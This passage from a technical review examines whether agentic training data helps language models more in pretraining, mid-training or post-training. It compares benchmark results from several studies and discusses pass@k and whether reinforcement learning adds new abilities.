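Here $a$ is the next action and $h$ is the history, including the task. At the start of a run, passing runs have an average weight of 25% in the raw data. The recipe triples the passing runs, which raises this to 50%. Failing runs often begin with sensible steps, so the mixture does the most harm where the two kinds of run diverge. The published experiments always add passing and failing runs together, so they don't show whether the failing runs helped.

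AgentFounder's text labels failed attempts only at the end. A language model reads from left to right, so the label can't influence its earlier choices, and it still learns to choose the recorded action at every step of a failed attempt. The label can teach the model to judge finished attempts, which is useful for choosing among several, but not which step caused the failure. An attempt with one bad decision out of ten gets the same "incorrect" label as an attempt with ten.

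Putting the verdict first would let a model learn different behaviour for successful and failed runs, and a developer could then ask for the successful kind. By Bayes' rule, the actions in successful runs follow

$$p(a\mid h,y{=}1)=p(a\mid h)\,\frac{P(y{=}1\mid h,a)}{P(y{=}1\mid h)}$$

so actions that raise the chance of success become more likely, and actions that lower it become less likely. This would still be imitation, and the estimates would be poor in situations that the recordings rarely reach.

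Another option is to change the task to match what the agent did. *AgentHER* (2026) applies this idea, called hindsight relabelling, to agent trajectories. If a user asked for a red kettle and the agent bought a blue one, the run becomes a successful example of buying a blue kettle. Processing 3,000 trajectories cost about $3, including a second model's check of every candidate, which is less than the cost of 200 new web-browsing runs with GPT-4o. The method works best when the agent completed something a user might want, so it is usually less useful for a half-finished repair with failing tests.

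Selective masking looks more promising for repairs like that. IQuest's developers can switch the loss on or off for individual tokens in mid-training, although they don't report using this on mistakes. A developer with the same control could keep a bad edit in the context without training the model to write it, then train on the error message and the correction that followed. Someone would first have to identify the bad edit, though, and judging individual steps is difficult, which is why Su and colleagues chose a single verdict for the whole attempt.

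## Whether earlier agentic training still helps after strong post-training

Training a base model on agentic data will usually make it a better agent than it was. That alone doesn't justify the expense, because developers post-train a model before anyone uses it as an agent, and post-training teaches much of the same behaviour. Write $S(m,p)$ for the final score of a model that went through mid-training $m$ and post-training $p$, and $S(0,p)$ for its score when the developer skips mid-training. The gain is

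$$\Delta(p) = S(m,p) - S(0,p)$$

and the dispute is about what happens to it as $p$ gets stronger. If the gain falls to zero, mid-training taught only what good post-training would have taught anyway, though it may still have saved some post-training. If it stays well above zero, late training isn't a full substitute.

The experiments on agents all measure mid-training. For pretraining itself, the nearest evidence comes from reasoning data.

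### AgentFounder with three SFT sets

Su and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, one as Alibaba released it and one after AgentFounder's mid-training. They used three SFT sets, each combining general conversations with records of research agents. SFT-A puts the conversations before the agent records, SFT-B mixes them throughout, and SFT-C uses records with summarised reasoning. The tests include Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions, and a Chinese version of BrowseComp.

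| SFT set | Mid-training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp (Chinese) | GAIA | HLE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | 26.9 | 29.8 | 67.0 | 23.5 | 36.80 |
| A | Yes | 31.4 | 35.6 | 72.8 | 30.4 | 42.55 |
| B | No | 28.6 | 35.6 | 71.8 | 27.0 | 40.75 |
| B | Yes | 39.9 | 43.3 | 72.8 | 31.5 | 46.88 |
| C | No | 24.5 | 36.7 | 68.9 | 27.9 | 39.50 |
| C | Yes | 38.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 28.9 | 45.95 |

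Mid-training helps in all 12 comparisons, with average gains of 5.75, 6.13 and 6.45 points across the three sets. The gain shows no sign of shrinking, but these sets are a poor test of whether it would shrink with stronger post-training. Their averages without mid-training are only four points apart, so they are different recipes of similar strength, and none includes RL. Some individual gains are also tiny. The GAIA test has 103 questions, so the 1.0-point gain with SFT-B amounts to one question.

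A bigger problem is that the mid-trained model was trained on about 300 billion more tokens than the comparison model. The extra text included web pages and Wikipedia as well as agent data, and part of it came in long windows. Any of these, or the additional training itself, could have helped.

The team's comparison of data types has the same weakness. The control is again the model with no mid-training, which scored 26.9 on BrowseComp, 29.8 on the Chinese version and 67.0 on GAIA, so the experiment can't separate the effect of agentic data from that of 50 billion tokens of other data. After 50 billion tokens of planning and reasoning examples, followed by SFT-A, the model scored 31.4, 37.0 and 72.8. When the 50 billion tokens also included recorded attempts with added options, it scored 31.4, 40.1 and 69.9. These two runs can be fairly compared with each other, and their scores hardly differ.

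It also hints at how noisy these scores are. Another of the team's comparisons includes what appears to be the same recipe (50 billion tokens of both data types in a single stage, then SFT-A), but there it scored 34.3 on the Chinese test instead of 40.1. If the recipes were identical, chance can move one benchmark by nearly six points.

As the team increased mid-training from zero to 315 billion tokens, average pass@3 rose from 54.2% to 62.2%, with nearly half of that rise in the first 15 billion tokens. With the same SFT set, a 50-billion-token version trained in two stages did at least as well as the full model on BrowseComp, its Chinese version and GAIA. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a similar curve for a small model with 340 billion tokens of agentic mid-training, with a large early improvement and slower gains afterwards. We would expect a quick early rise if much of the benefit is familiarity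 with the format of tool use, which SFT can also teach.

Su and colleagues also cite SFT loss as evidence for their view that models have to learn too much at once during post-training. Over 1,340 steps of identical SFT, the ordinary model's loss fell to 0.8656 and the mid-trained model's to 0.7953 (perplexities of about 2.38 and 2.22). However, the mid-training corpus included discarded trajectories from earlier rounds of post-training, and a model already trained on similar text will predict the SFT set better whether or not the two kinds of learning conflict.

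### A gain that shrinks in daVinci-Dev

*daVinci-Dev* varies the strength of post-training much more. Its weak SFT uses SWE-smith, a public set of 0.11 billion tokens recorded mostly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its strong SFT uses the project's own 0.7 billion tokens of passing runs by GLM-4.6. The mid-training in this comparison uses only workflows reconstructed from pull requests. Scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over four evaluation runs.

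| Qwen2.5 base model | SFT | No mid-training | With mid-training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | Weak | 34.8 | 39.5 | 4.7 |
| 32 billion parameters | Strong | 53.0 | 54.1 | 1.1 |
| 72 billion parameters | Weak | 38.0 | 46.4 | 8.4 |
| 72 billion parameters | Strong | 56.6 | 58.2 | 1.6 |

The gain from mid-training shrinks partly because a stronger model has fewer unsolved tasks left, but that doesn't explain most of the drop. Mid-training removed 13.5% of the larger model's failures with weak SFT (8.4 of 62.0 points) and 3.7% with strong SFT (1.6 of 43.4). The 1.6-point gain is eight tasks out of 500, from one training run of each kind.

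Adding recorded agent runs to the mid-training mix raised the scores after strong SFT to 58.5 for the larger model and 56.1 for the smaller one. Those runs include all the passing runs in the strong SFT set, so part of this gain may come from training on them more often. The mix also matters, since mid-training on the Python workflows alone left the larger model at 56.5, no better than without mid-training.

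The effect is starker in Kimi-Dev, an earlier open coding model built on the same 72-billion-parameter base. It went through about 150 billion tokens of mid-training and then RL. With weak SFT it scored 48.6, which is 10.6 points above the base model with weak SFT alone. *daVinci-Dev* also applied its strong SFT to the finished Kimi-Dev model, which then scored 56.2, slightly below the base model's 56.6 with strong SFT. This isn't a clean test of mid-training, because Kimi-Dev's RL trained it on a fixed sequence of repair steps instead of free tool use, which may have made it a worse starting point for SFT.

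For these models, strong SFT and mid-training mostly substitute for each other, and SFT needs far fewer tokens per point gained. Moving from weak to strong SFT took about 3 billion more tokens, counting all five passes, and added 18.6 points to the larger model. Mid-training on 68.6 billion tokens added 8.4. A developer who has good recordings gets more from using them in SFT than from a large corpus of reconstructed workflows.

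But the result could also be due to a limit that neither method can raise, such as Qwen2.5's knowledge of software. If so, a difference might appear with a newer base model or a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified.

### A larger test at NVIDIA

Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, using two Nemotron 3.5 models, Lightning (30 billion parameters) and Super (120 billion). Their short SFT ran for 33 billion tokens and their full SFT for 100 billion, far more than *daVinci-Dev*'s. They describe the full SFT as close to saturation, meaning that further SFT would add little.

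Lightning was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, mostly natural software data such as repositories, pull requests and build logs. Agent trajectories made up about a tenth of the mix in one version, and the other version had none.

| Lightning's mid-training | SFT | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short | 57.1 | 48.6 | 22.1 |
| Software data only | Short | 56.1 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
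| With trajectories | Short | 57.9 | 56.8 | 20.1 |
| None | Full | 59.7 | 55.9 | 22.9 |
| Software data only | Full | 60.5 | 57.1 | 18.5 |
| With trajectories | Full | 63.5 | 59.6 | 25.1 |

Longer SFT did not consistently reduce the gain, which grew from 0.8 to 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified but fell from 8.2 to 3.7 on the multilingual version. The two mid-trained models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the trajectories. After full SFT, the trajectories added 3.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.5 on the multilingual version. The 6.6-point gap on Terminal-Bench is less reliable, because that test has only 89 tasks and the model without trajectories scored unusually low on it.

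A longer run, to 500 billion tokens, left Lightning ahead after full SFT by 3.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, 7.0 on the multilingual version and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the SWE-bench Verified gain had appeared by 100 billion tokens.

Two of Singhal and colleagues' results for Super approximate a comparison they didn't run directly, between mid-training and using a similar number of tokens for SFT. One model had 65 billion tokens of mid-training and short SFT, while the other had only full SFT. Each processed roughly 100 billion tokens after pretraining.

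| Super's training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE | BrowseComp subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion mid-training, short SFT | 71.9 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 10.4 | 65.0 |
| No mid-training, full SFT | 72.9 | 69.0 | 53.9 | 11.7 | 61.8 |
| 280 billion mid-training, full SFT | 74.3 | 67.9 | 51.8 | 15.7 | 64.8 |

At equal length, SFT alone scored higher on all four coding benchmarks and lower on BrowseComp. NVIDIA kept its best trajectories for SFT, so the comparison reflects data quality as well as training stage. Still, it suggests extending SFT until it stops helping before adding mid-training. Mid-training can then improve results further, as the last row of the table shows for DeepSWE, a set of long coding tasks written from scratch. The evidence for this is weak, because the 4.0-point gain comes from one training run on a test where scores vary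 by about 2 points, and the same model scored 2.1 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro than the one without mid-training.

Mid-training helped most clearly when the team changed scaffolds. After full SFT, it added 3.8 points to Lightning's SWE-bench Verified score in OpenHands, the team's usual scaffold for that test, but an average of 11.6 points across six scaffolds. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the score rose from 42.1 to 61.1. Testing in a single familiar scaffold may therefore miss most of the gain. But the mid-training trajectories came from more than ten scaffolds, including Codex, and a developer could have put more of that variety into SFT instead.

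Another of their experiments shows that SFT doesn't fully erase the effects of earlier training. They ran the 100-billion-token mid-training twice, once with tool output masked from the loss and once unmasked, and then applied identical SFT. The masked model scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified and the unmasked one 27.5%. Both runs used an earlier, weaker SFT recipe, so the full recipe might have narrowed the gap. The result is also the best evidence so far that training a model to predict tool output does more harm than good, at least with trajectories like these.

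### SPT's comparison at equal tokens

Singhal and colleagues compared trajectories with other software data. Sun and colleagues also included ordinary text, and they repeated every run with five random seeds, which makes their experiment the nearest to a fair test of mid-training data. They took three base models from before their developers' own mid-training. Each model then had either no mid-training or one pass over 347.8 million tokens of one of three corpora:

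- Dolmino, a general mid-training mix from the developers of OLMo
- AgentBank, a collection of agent trajectories
- their own corpus of skill packages

Each model then went through SFT on either function calls or general instructions. The scores are averages over four tool-use benchmarks.

| Model and SFT | No mid-training | General text | Trajectories | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion, function calls | 13.85 | 18.20 | 20.62 | 25.40 |
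| 1.6 billion, general | 12.94 | 15.56 | 17.98 | 22.06 |
| 3 billion, function calls | 21.44 | 25.78 | 28.52 | 38.43 |
| 3 billion, general | 20.52 | 24.16 | 26.03 | 33.80 |
| 7 billion, function calls | 28.50 | 33.33 | 44.05 | 53.46 |
| 7 billion, general | 26.49 | 30.41 | 41.03 | 45.82 |

As the general-text column shows, ordinary text added between 2.6 and 4.8 points to tool-use scores, which is between a fifth and two fifths of what skills added. Without this control, readers would have credited the whole gain to the skills. The share may differ for AgentFounder and *daVinci-Dev*, which started from finished base models that probably had less to gain from more general text.

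Agentic data did better than general text in every row. Trajectories beat general text by about 2 to 3 points on the two smaller models and by more than 10 on the largest, although over half of that larger lead came from MetaTool, a test of choosing the right tool. Skills beat trajectories by another 4 to 10 points, but that comparison is less even than the token counts suggest because the two corpora cover different tasks. About 44% of the AgentBank tokens are about household tasks in simulated environments and only 11% are about code, shells and databases, while 36% of the skill packages are about code and software.

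At each size, skills helped more after function-call SFT than after general SFT. This looks like the opposite of *daVinci-Dev*'s result, since more relevant post-training increased the gain. But without mid-training, function-call SFT put the largest model only two points above general SFT, so neither recipe produced a capable agent for mid-training to improve. The team also tested only short tasks, with at most nine turns in ToolEyes. The experiment gives good evidence that agentic data beats ordinary text at equal length, but it doesn't show what happens to the gain after strong post-training.

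### After reinforcement learning

Sun and colleagues ran a second experiment with RL, on three versions of a model with only 360 million parameters. They gave each mid-trained version the same number of mid-training tokens, then gave all three versions the same general SFT and RL.

| Mid-training | API-Bank | MetaTool | APTBench | ToolEyes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.44 | 1.16 | 4.54 | 8.64 | 4.95 |
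| General text | 7.69 | 4.75 | 7.66 | 8.90 | 7.25 |
| Skills | 15.93 | 10.88 | 9.43 | 11.52 | 11.94 |

The model trained on skills kept its lead after RL. The RL used only mathematics and instruction-following tasks, with no tool use, so the result shows that RL on other tasks didn't erase the benefit, but not whether RL with tool use would have let the other two models catch up. No version was trained on trajectories.

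Jiang and colleagues compared Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, with and without mid-training on their tool-use corpus. They trained both versions with SFT on 100,000 tool-use examples, then trained some with RL in 526 synthetic tool-use environments. Mid-training improved results under both SFT and RL on three benchmarks, covering function calls, simulated customer service and real tool servers, and RL usually added to the gain. This is the most direct evidence that the benefit remains after post-training on tool use. But the models without mid-training received no extra tokens in its place, and more than half of the mid-training corpus was ordinary technical documents, so extra training on general text may account for part of the difference.

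NVIDIA's RL check lasted only 20 steps. The mid-trained Lightning model began 2.0 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified and finished 2.6 ahead, but neither model improved, so Singhal and colleagues conclude only that the lead survived the start of RL. They also kept only tasks that both models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This excluded tasks that the mid-trained model could learn from but the other could never solve, which is where earlier training should matter most according to the cold-start argument.

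Experiments that stop after SFT could underrate mid-training for another reason. Singhal and colleagues report, from their own work and that of others, that very long SFT can reduce how much a model later gains from RL. Moving agentic data into mid-training would let a developer keep SFT short. On this view, a model with full SFT alone might match a mid-trained one before RL and fall behind during it. However, large amounts of agent data in mid-training could also reduce gains from RL, as Microsoft AI warned about large sets of traces. Singhal and colleagues limit trajectories to 10–15% of the mix for this reason, but nobody has yet measured whether that is low enough.

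### The parallel from reasoning data

In the experiment by Akter and colleagues, doubling the amount of SFT raised the baseline's average to 34.0. The models that had reasoning data from the start of pretraining still scored higher, with averages from 37.3 to 51.0.

Even so, doubling SFT closed more than half of the baseline's gap to the weakest early-reasoning model. The baseline had averaged 29.9 with the same amount of high-quality SFT data as the other models. With doubled SFT, the baseline was slightly ahead of that model in science (40.7 to 40.0) and close in mathematics (48.1 to 50.5), but well behind in code (14.6 to 24.8). One doubling can't show where the baseline would have stopped improving, but it still trailed the strongest model by 17 points, and it is hard to believe that a little more SFT would have closed that gap.

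Akter and colleagues describe the early advantage as widening at every stage of post-training. Four of their benchmarks appear at every stage, and the lead of the strongest model over the baseline moves in different directions:

| Benchmark | Lead after pretraining | Lead after SFT | Lead after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 25.4 | 11.6 | 9.2 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 25.0 | 21.0 | 15.1 |
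| MMLU (general knowledge) | 3.8 | 21.4 | 31.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 11.0 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

In mathematics, each step of post-training reduced the lead of the model trained on early reasoning data. The lead grew on the knowledge tests, but on MMLU this was mostly because the baseline's score fell from 61.7 to 52.1 to 41.1. The evaluation program changed after pretraining, which might explain the first fall but not the second. Over the eight benchmarks with scores both before and after RL, the lead shrank from 20.8 points to 18.7. Early reasoning data seems to have protected the model's knowledge during post-training, and it gave the model an advantage in mathematics that later training reduced but did not eliminate.

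Akter and colleagues' averages also suggest that early data added more after high-quality SFT (about 15 points) than after SFT on larger sets of mixed quality (about 6). These estimates assume that the overall baseline score of 26.6 averages the same three SFT sets as the corresponding score for the early-reasoning models. In *daVinci-Dev* the gain shrank as SFT improved, so $\Delta(p)$ can change in either direction. The results may differ because Akter and colleagues' models had only 1 trillion tokens of pretraining, which may have left the baseline too weak to learn much from long, difficult SFT examples. In contrast, a finished Qwen2.5 model was able to learn from GLM-4.6's recordings.

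### What a decisive experiment needs

To find out whether agentic data belongs before post-training, a developer would need at least four versions of the same base model:

1. One with no additional training before post-training.
2. One with mid-training on ordinary text and code.
3. One with mid-training on agentic data, using the same number of tokens as the ordinary text.
4. One with no mid-training, in which the agentic data from version 3 goes into a longer SFT stage.

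Comparing versions 2 and 3 shows what the agentic content adds beyond extra training. Versions 3 and 4 use the same data at different stages, so comparing them shows whether the stage matters. Both should use the same loss mask, since NVIDIA's ten-point difference shows that the mask alone could decide the result.

Each version then needs several strengths of post-training, including a weak SFT set, an SFT set large enough that adding more no longer helps, and the large SFT set followed by RL on tool use until scores level off. The RL tasks should come from a common pool that includes some the weaker models can't yet solve. Versions 2 to 4 should also use the same total compute, counting both generating attempts and training on them. Matching the number of RL steps wouldn't equalize compute, because the mid-trained Lightning model wrote 12% fewer tokens per attempt and so used less compute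 at each step.

Small gains also require repeated training. If scores from separate training runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the developer trains each version $n$ times, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma$ at 1 point, *daVinci-Dev*'s gain of 1.6 points would reach twice its standard error only with at least four training runs of each version. Its developers evaluated the same trained model four times, which doesn't measure variation between training runs. Four versions at three strengths of post-training, with four repeats each, would require 48 final models. Each would need testing in several scaffolds, including some absent from its training data.

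That is expensive but feasible with a small model, particularly since the three strengths of post-training can share one mid-training run. To test agentic data in pretraining itself, the developer would need a fifth version that spreads the same data through the original run, and a baseline pretrained in the same way. That means pretraining models from scratch, as Akter and colleagues did. Using small models would save money, but Microsoft AI's trials of data mixes suggest that relying on them is risky.

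## Where in training agentic ability appears

The value of early agentic data depends partly on what a model can already do before post-training begins. There are three separate questions here:

- When can someone draw the ability out, by sampling many attempts, choosing a helpful prompt or training the model briefly?
- When does the model use tools sensibly without such help?
- When does it succeed nearly every time?

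Estimates of when agentic ability appears in training can differ widely depending on the test. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, ran base models as agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters solved 4.3% of them when it had to write its tool calls in JSON, a rigid data format. It solved 33.0% when it used a mix of Markdown and XML, which looks more like ordinary web text. Testing only in JSON would have made the model seem barely able to act as an agent.

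### From one attempt to many

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, measures whether an ability is within reach. If a model solves a task in 2% of independent attempts, its pass@64 is $1-0.98^{64}$, or about 73%. Reliability is a much harder standard:

| Success per attempt | At least one success in 8 | At least one success in 64 | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% | Almost never |
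| 30% | 94% | Almost always | 0.007% |
| 90% | Almost always | Almost always | 43% |

In practice, researchers record $n$ attempts, count the $c$ successes, and estimate pass@k as

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include a success. With two successes in eight attempts, pass@4 comes to 79%.

The table describes a single task, but a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. In tests by Qin and colleagues, Xiaomi's base model MiMo-V2.5 solved an average of 37.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 98% of them at least once in eight attempts, and almost none all eight times. It actually solved 59.4% at least once and 16.4% all eight times, so it was already reliable on some tasks while failing every attempt at others.

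Repeated failure doesn't prove that a task is impossible for a model. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail 64 times in a row about 53% of the time.

### Whether RL adds new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to argue that RL mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It compares models before and after RL on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

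RL can raise a model's average success per attempt while lowering its pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises its success rate to 60% on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average success per attempt rises from 2% to 30%, while average pass@64 falls from 73% to 50%.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large $k$, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had correct reasoning. On the only two problems they checked, the base model also gave high probability to the RL model's solutions. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every $k$ they tested. If agents behave the same way, a model could learn things from a stronger agent's trajectories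 that it would not learn from its own RL.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes the same pattern in a working project. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the RL model solved 19, including none of the 10 that the base model had missed. The team therefore cancelled a longer RL run. It had not tested ProRL, a recipe that trains for more steps on more varied tasks and periodically resets the reference model used to limit drift during training. ProRL's developers make stronger claims that RL adds new abilities.

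Other results also suggest that the limit isn't fixed. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), the RL model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model at up to 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the opposite using models from the same project, so the result may depend on the base model and the benchmark.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides a clearer counterexample. It used puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model never solved in repeated attempts. To overcome the cold-start problem, the researchers first rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed, then switched to rewarding only full solutions. After training, pass@k had risen by nearly 100 points.

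None of these experiments involves an agent using tools over several turns, a setting where Yue and colleagues say RL might do more. Benchmark gains like SWE-1.7's can't show whether it does, because greater reliability alone could produce those gains.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested it with a search tool. They used questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the agent must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they trained one copy by RL on 200 questions and another by SFT on expert trajectories for the same questions. Then each model made 64 attempts at 100 new questions of this kind:

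| Model | Questions solved at least once | Distinct search sequences per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77 | 40.1 |
| After SFT | 73 | 14.7 |
| After RL | 81 | 45.5 |

On a single attempt, the RL model was slightly worse than the original (33.5% against 36.3%), so RL seems to have widened the range of solvable questions without improving reliability. But the four-question lead is weak evidence. The RL model solved five questions that the original didn't and missed one that the original solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The original model may also have been able to solve some of those five, since 64 attempts often miss a rare success. Zhai and colleagues' analysis suggests that RL shifted the model towards strategies it already had.

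Their comparison of RL with SFT is stronger. RL solved nine questions that SFT missed, while SFT solved one that RL missed. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The drop in distinct searches after SFT is consistent with Microsoft AI's concern that imitation can leave a model with little room to explore, although 200 expert trajectories are a very narrow set.

*KARL* (2026), which trains search agents by RL, reports that the trained model does better with two attempts than its starting model does with sixteen. This is a large practical gain, but it could come from improved reliability rather than a new ability. For example, a model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 28% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If RL raises its success rate to 20%, it has a 36% chance with two attempts, but the original model would have a 73% chance with 64. To show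 a new ability, researchers need to compare both models at the same large number of attempts, $k$.

### How much earlier exposure RL needs

These disputes are hard to settle with commercial base models because outsiders don't know exactly what those models were trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems. Each problem starts as a graph of quantities that depend on one another, and the number of operations sets its difficulty. A template then turns the graph into a story, such as one about animals in a zoo. A solution counts as correct only if every step and the answer are right.

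In one experiment, pretraining used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL then improved pass@1 on problems in that range but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. RL added ability on harder problems when it trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, some of which the base model could solve within 128 attempts. This training also helped on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The gain in pass@128 reached 42 points when the training problems were suitably difficult, but disappeared when they were too easy or too hard. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the conflicting results, because ProRL's gains came on synthetic tasks where base models do poorly, while standard mathematics and coding tests use problems that are already familiar to base models.

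Another experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second kind of story. Pretraining included problems of every difficulty in the first kind, but only the simplest, two-operation problems in the second. RL then used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the harder skills to it. At 1%, the model learned to solve problems of that kind with up to 20 operations.

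This is encouraging for early agentic data if tool use is mostly a new setting for skills that a model has already learned from text, as Meituan's team suggests. A small number of simple examples might then be enough for RL to build on. But it isn't clear whether the share of the data or the total amount matters. In this experiment, 1% was about 100 million tokens. GLM-4.5's trajectories made up at most about 0.4% of its tokens before post-training, which is a smaller share but could be close to 100 billion tokens.

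Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL. On the hardest problems, using both beat RL alone by 10.8%. Mid-training with a little RL gave the best single-attempt scores on problems just beyond the pretraining range, while the hardest problems needed more RL. Their mid-training was next-token prediction on solutions to the same kinds of problems used in RL, which is almost the same as SFT. The result is therefore limited in the same way as the cold-start argument.

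RL can also work early in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and ran RL from checkpoints along the way. RL from the 4-billion-token checkpoint raised the model's score on school mathematics from about 2% to 18%. Some runs from checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and a fifth of the pretraining data was mathematics, so a typical model might need more pretraining. For harder mathematics, adding 10 billion tokens of relevant pretraining data increased the gain from RL much more than quadrupling the model's size did.

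In their experiments, RL straight from a checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, and the narrowing appeared only when SFT came first. Prior SFT can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' findings, because their mathematics models also went straight from base model to RL. But it might if Qwen2.5's pretraining already included material resembling SFT data.

A model's current score can be a poor guide to how much RL could improve it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same RL to two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 7B that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. The best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best from the other reached 55%. RL barely helped early in pretraining, but rewarding correct answers worked later. Once mid-training began, even random rewards sometimes produced large gains. Because random rewards contain no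 information about which answers are right, the ability must already have been in the model, even though it usually answered wrongly. These results are from the best runs, and average gains from random rewards were much smaller.

### Tool use across checkpoints

Few studies follow tool use through pretraining, and the most direct is by Qin and colleagues. Their method, ASAP, has a base model continue a written record of an agent's work. The first three steps come from a post-trained model's attempt, and the base model receives one short hint if it gives up without editing anything or repeats itself. ASAP therefore measures what a base model can do with a little help.

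One study tested nine checkpoints of its own 30-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified. By the end of the second of five training stages, before training on any trajectories, the model made valid tool calls 97.1% of the time but solved only 10.2% of tasks. The third stage added trajectories and longer documents. After it, the model solved 27.3% of tasks, and it edited files and ran tests more often. The last two stages raised the score by only 3.4 points.

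The score jumped in the stage that added agentic trajectories, but that stage also lengthened the training window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Earlier checkpoints were tested on inputs longer than those they had trained on, which may have lowered their scores. A control that lengthened the window without adding trajectories would show how much each change contributed. Some ability was growing even without trajectories, since the score rose by 2.2 points over the last third of the first stage.

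*daVinci-Dev* provides a curve for models that need neither the opening steps nor SFT. As mid-training continued, SWE-bench Verified scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps ($R^2$ about 0.90), reaching 49.9% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 54.9% for the 72-billion one. On a curve like this,

$$S(t) \approx a + b\log t$$

so each doubling of training adds about the same number of points, and each further point takes more training than the last. *daVinci-Dev* takes the steady rise as a sign that more training would help. That may be true for a while, but a logarithm never levels off and a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so the fit can't show where the gains would stop.

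The models could work without SFT only when mid-training included real recorded runs, not just workflows rebuilt from pull requests. The runs alone took the larger model to 47.1%. Adding 41.9 billion tokens of Python workflows, which made up about nine-tenths of the combined mix, took it to 54.8%. The runs used the same scaffold as the test and included the strong SFT set, so a model tested "without SFT" had already trained on that data during mid-training.

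Reliable behaviour seems to appear even later. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, MiMo-V2.5 solved 37.7% of tasks before post-training and 74.0% after it. After a failed test, the post-trained version made a valid new edit 57% of the time, twice as often as the base model. The two versions ran in different scaffolds, so post-training may not account for the whole difference.

Developers may care most about how good a checkpoint becomes after post-training. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this by applying the same post-training to a checkpoint every 50,000 steps and then testing function calls. Late in pretraining, ordinary benchmark scores could keep rising while tool use after post-training stopped improving. This happened as the gap between pass@16 and pass@1 narrowed, which suggests that post-training had fewer occasional successes to turn into reliable ones.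 Code benchmark scores best predicted the final tool-use score, but this correlation doesn't show that code training caused the improvement.

A small gap can also mean that the model can do almost nothing. For a single task, the gap is largest when the model succeeds about 17% of the time.

Open models would make such studies easier to repeat. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model designed partly for tool use, but there seems to be no published curve of tool use across its checkpoints. The nearest evidence on planning is in *How2Everything* (2026), which scores how well models write how-to procedures. The OLMo-2 7B results, with token counts from the checkpoint list in Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, and from Mao and colleagues, are:

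| OLMo-2 7B checkpoint | Score |
|---|---|
| 38 billion tokens | 0.09 |
| 391 billion | 4.74 |
| 785 billion | 7.10 |
| 2.3 trillion | 8.39 |
| 3.9 trillion, end of pretraining | 10.43 |
| After mid-training | 22.29 |
| After post-training | 27.36 |

The score rose slowly through pretraining and then more than doubled in mid-training. The 1-billion-parameter model also improved most in mid-training, from 1.59 to 6.39, and post-training lowered its score slightly. A model can practise writing procedures on ordinary text more easily than it can practise carrying them out, so tool use could improve at different points in training.

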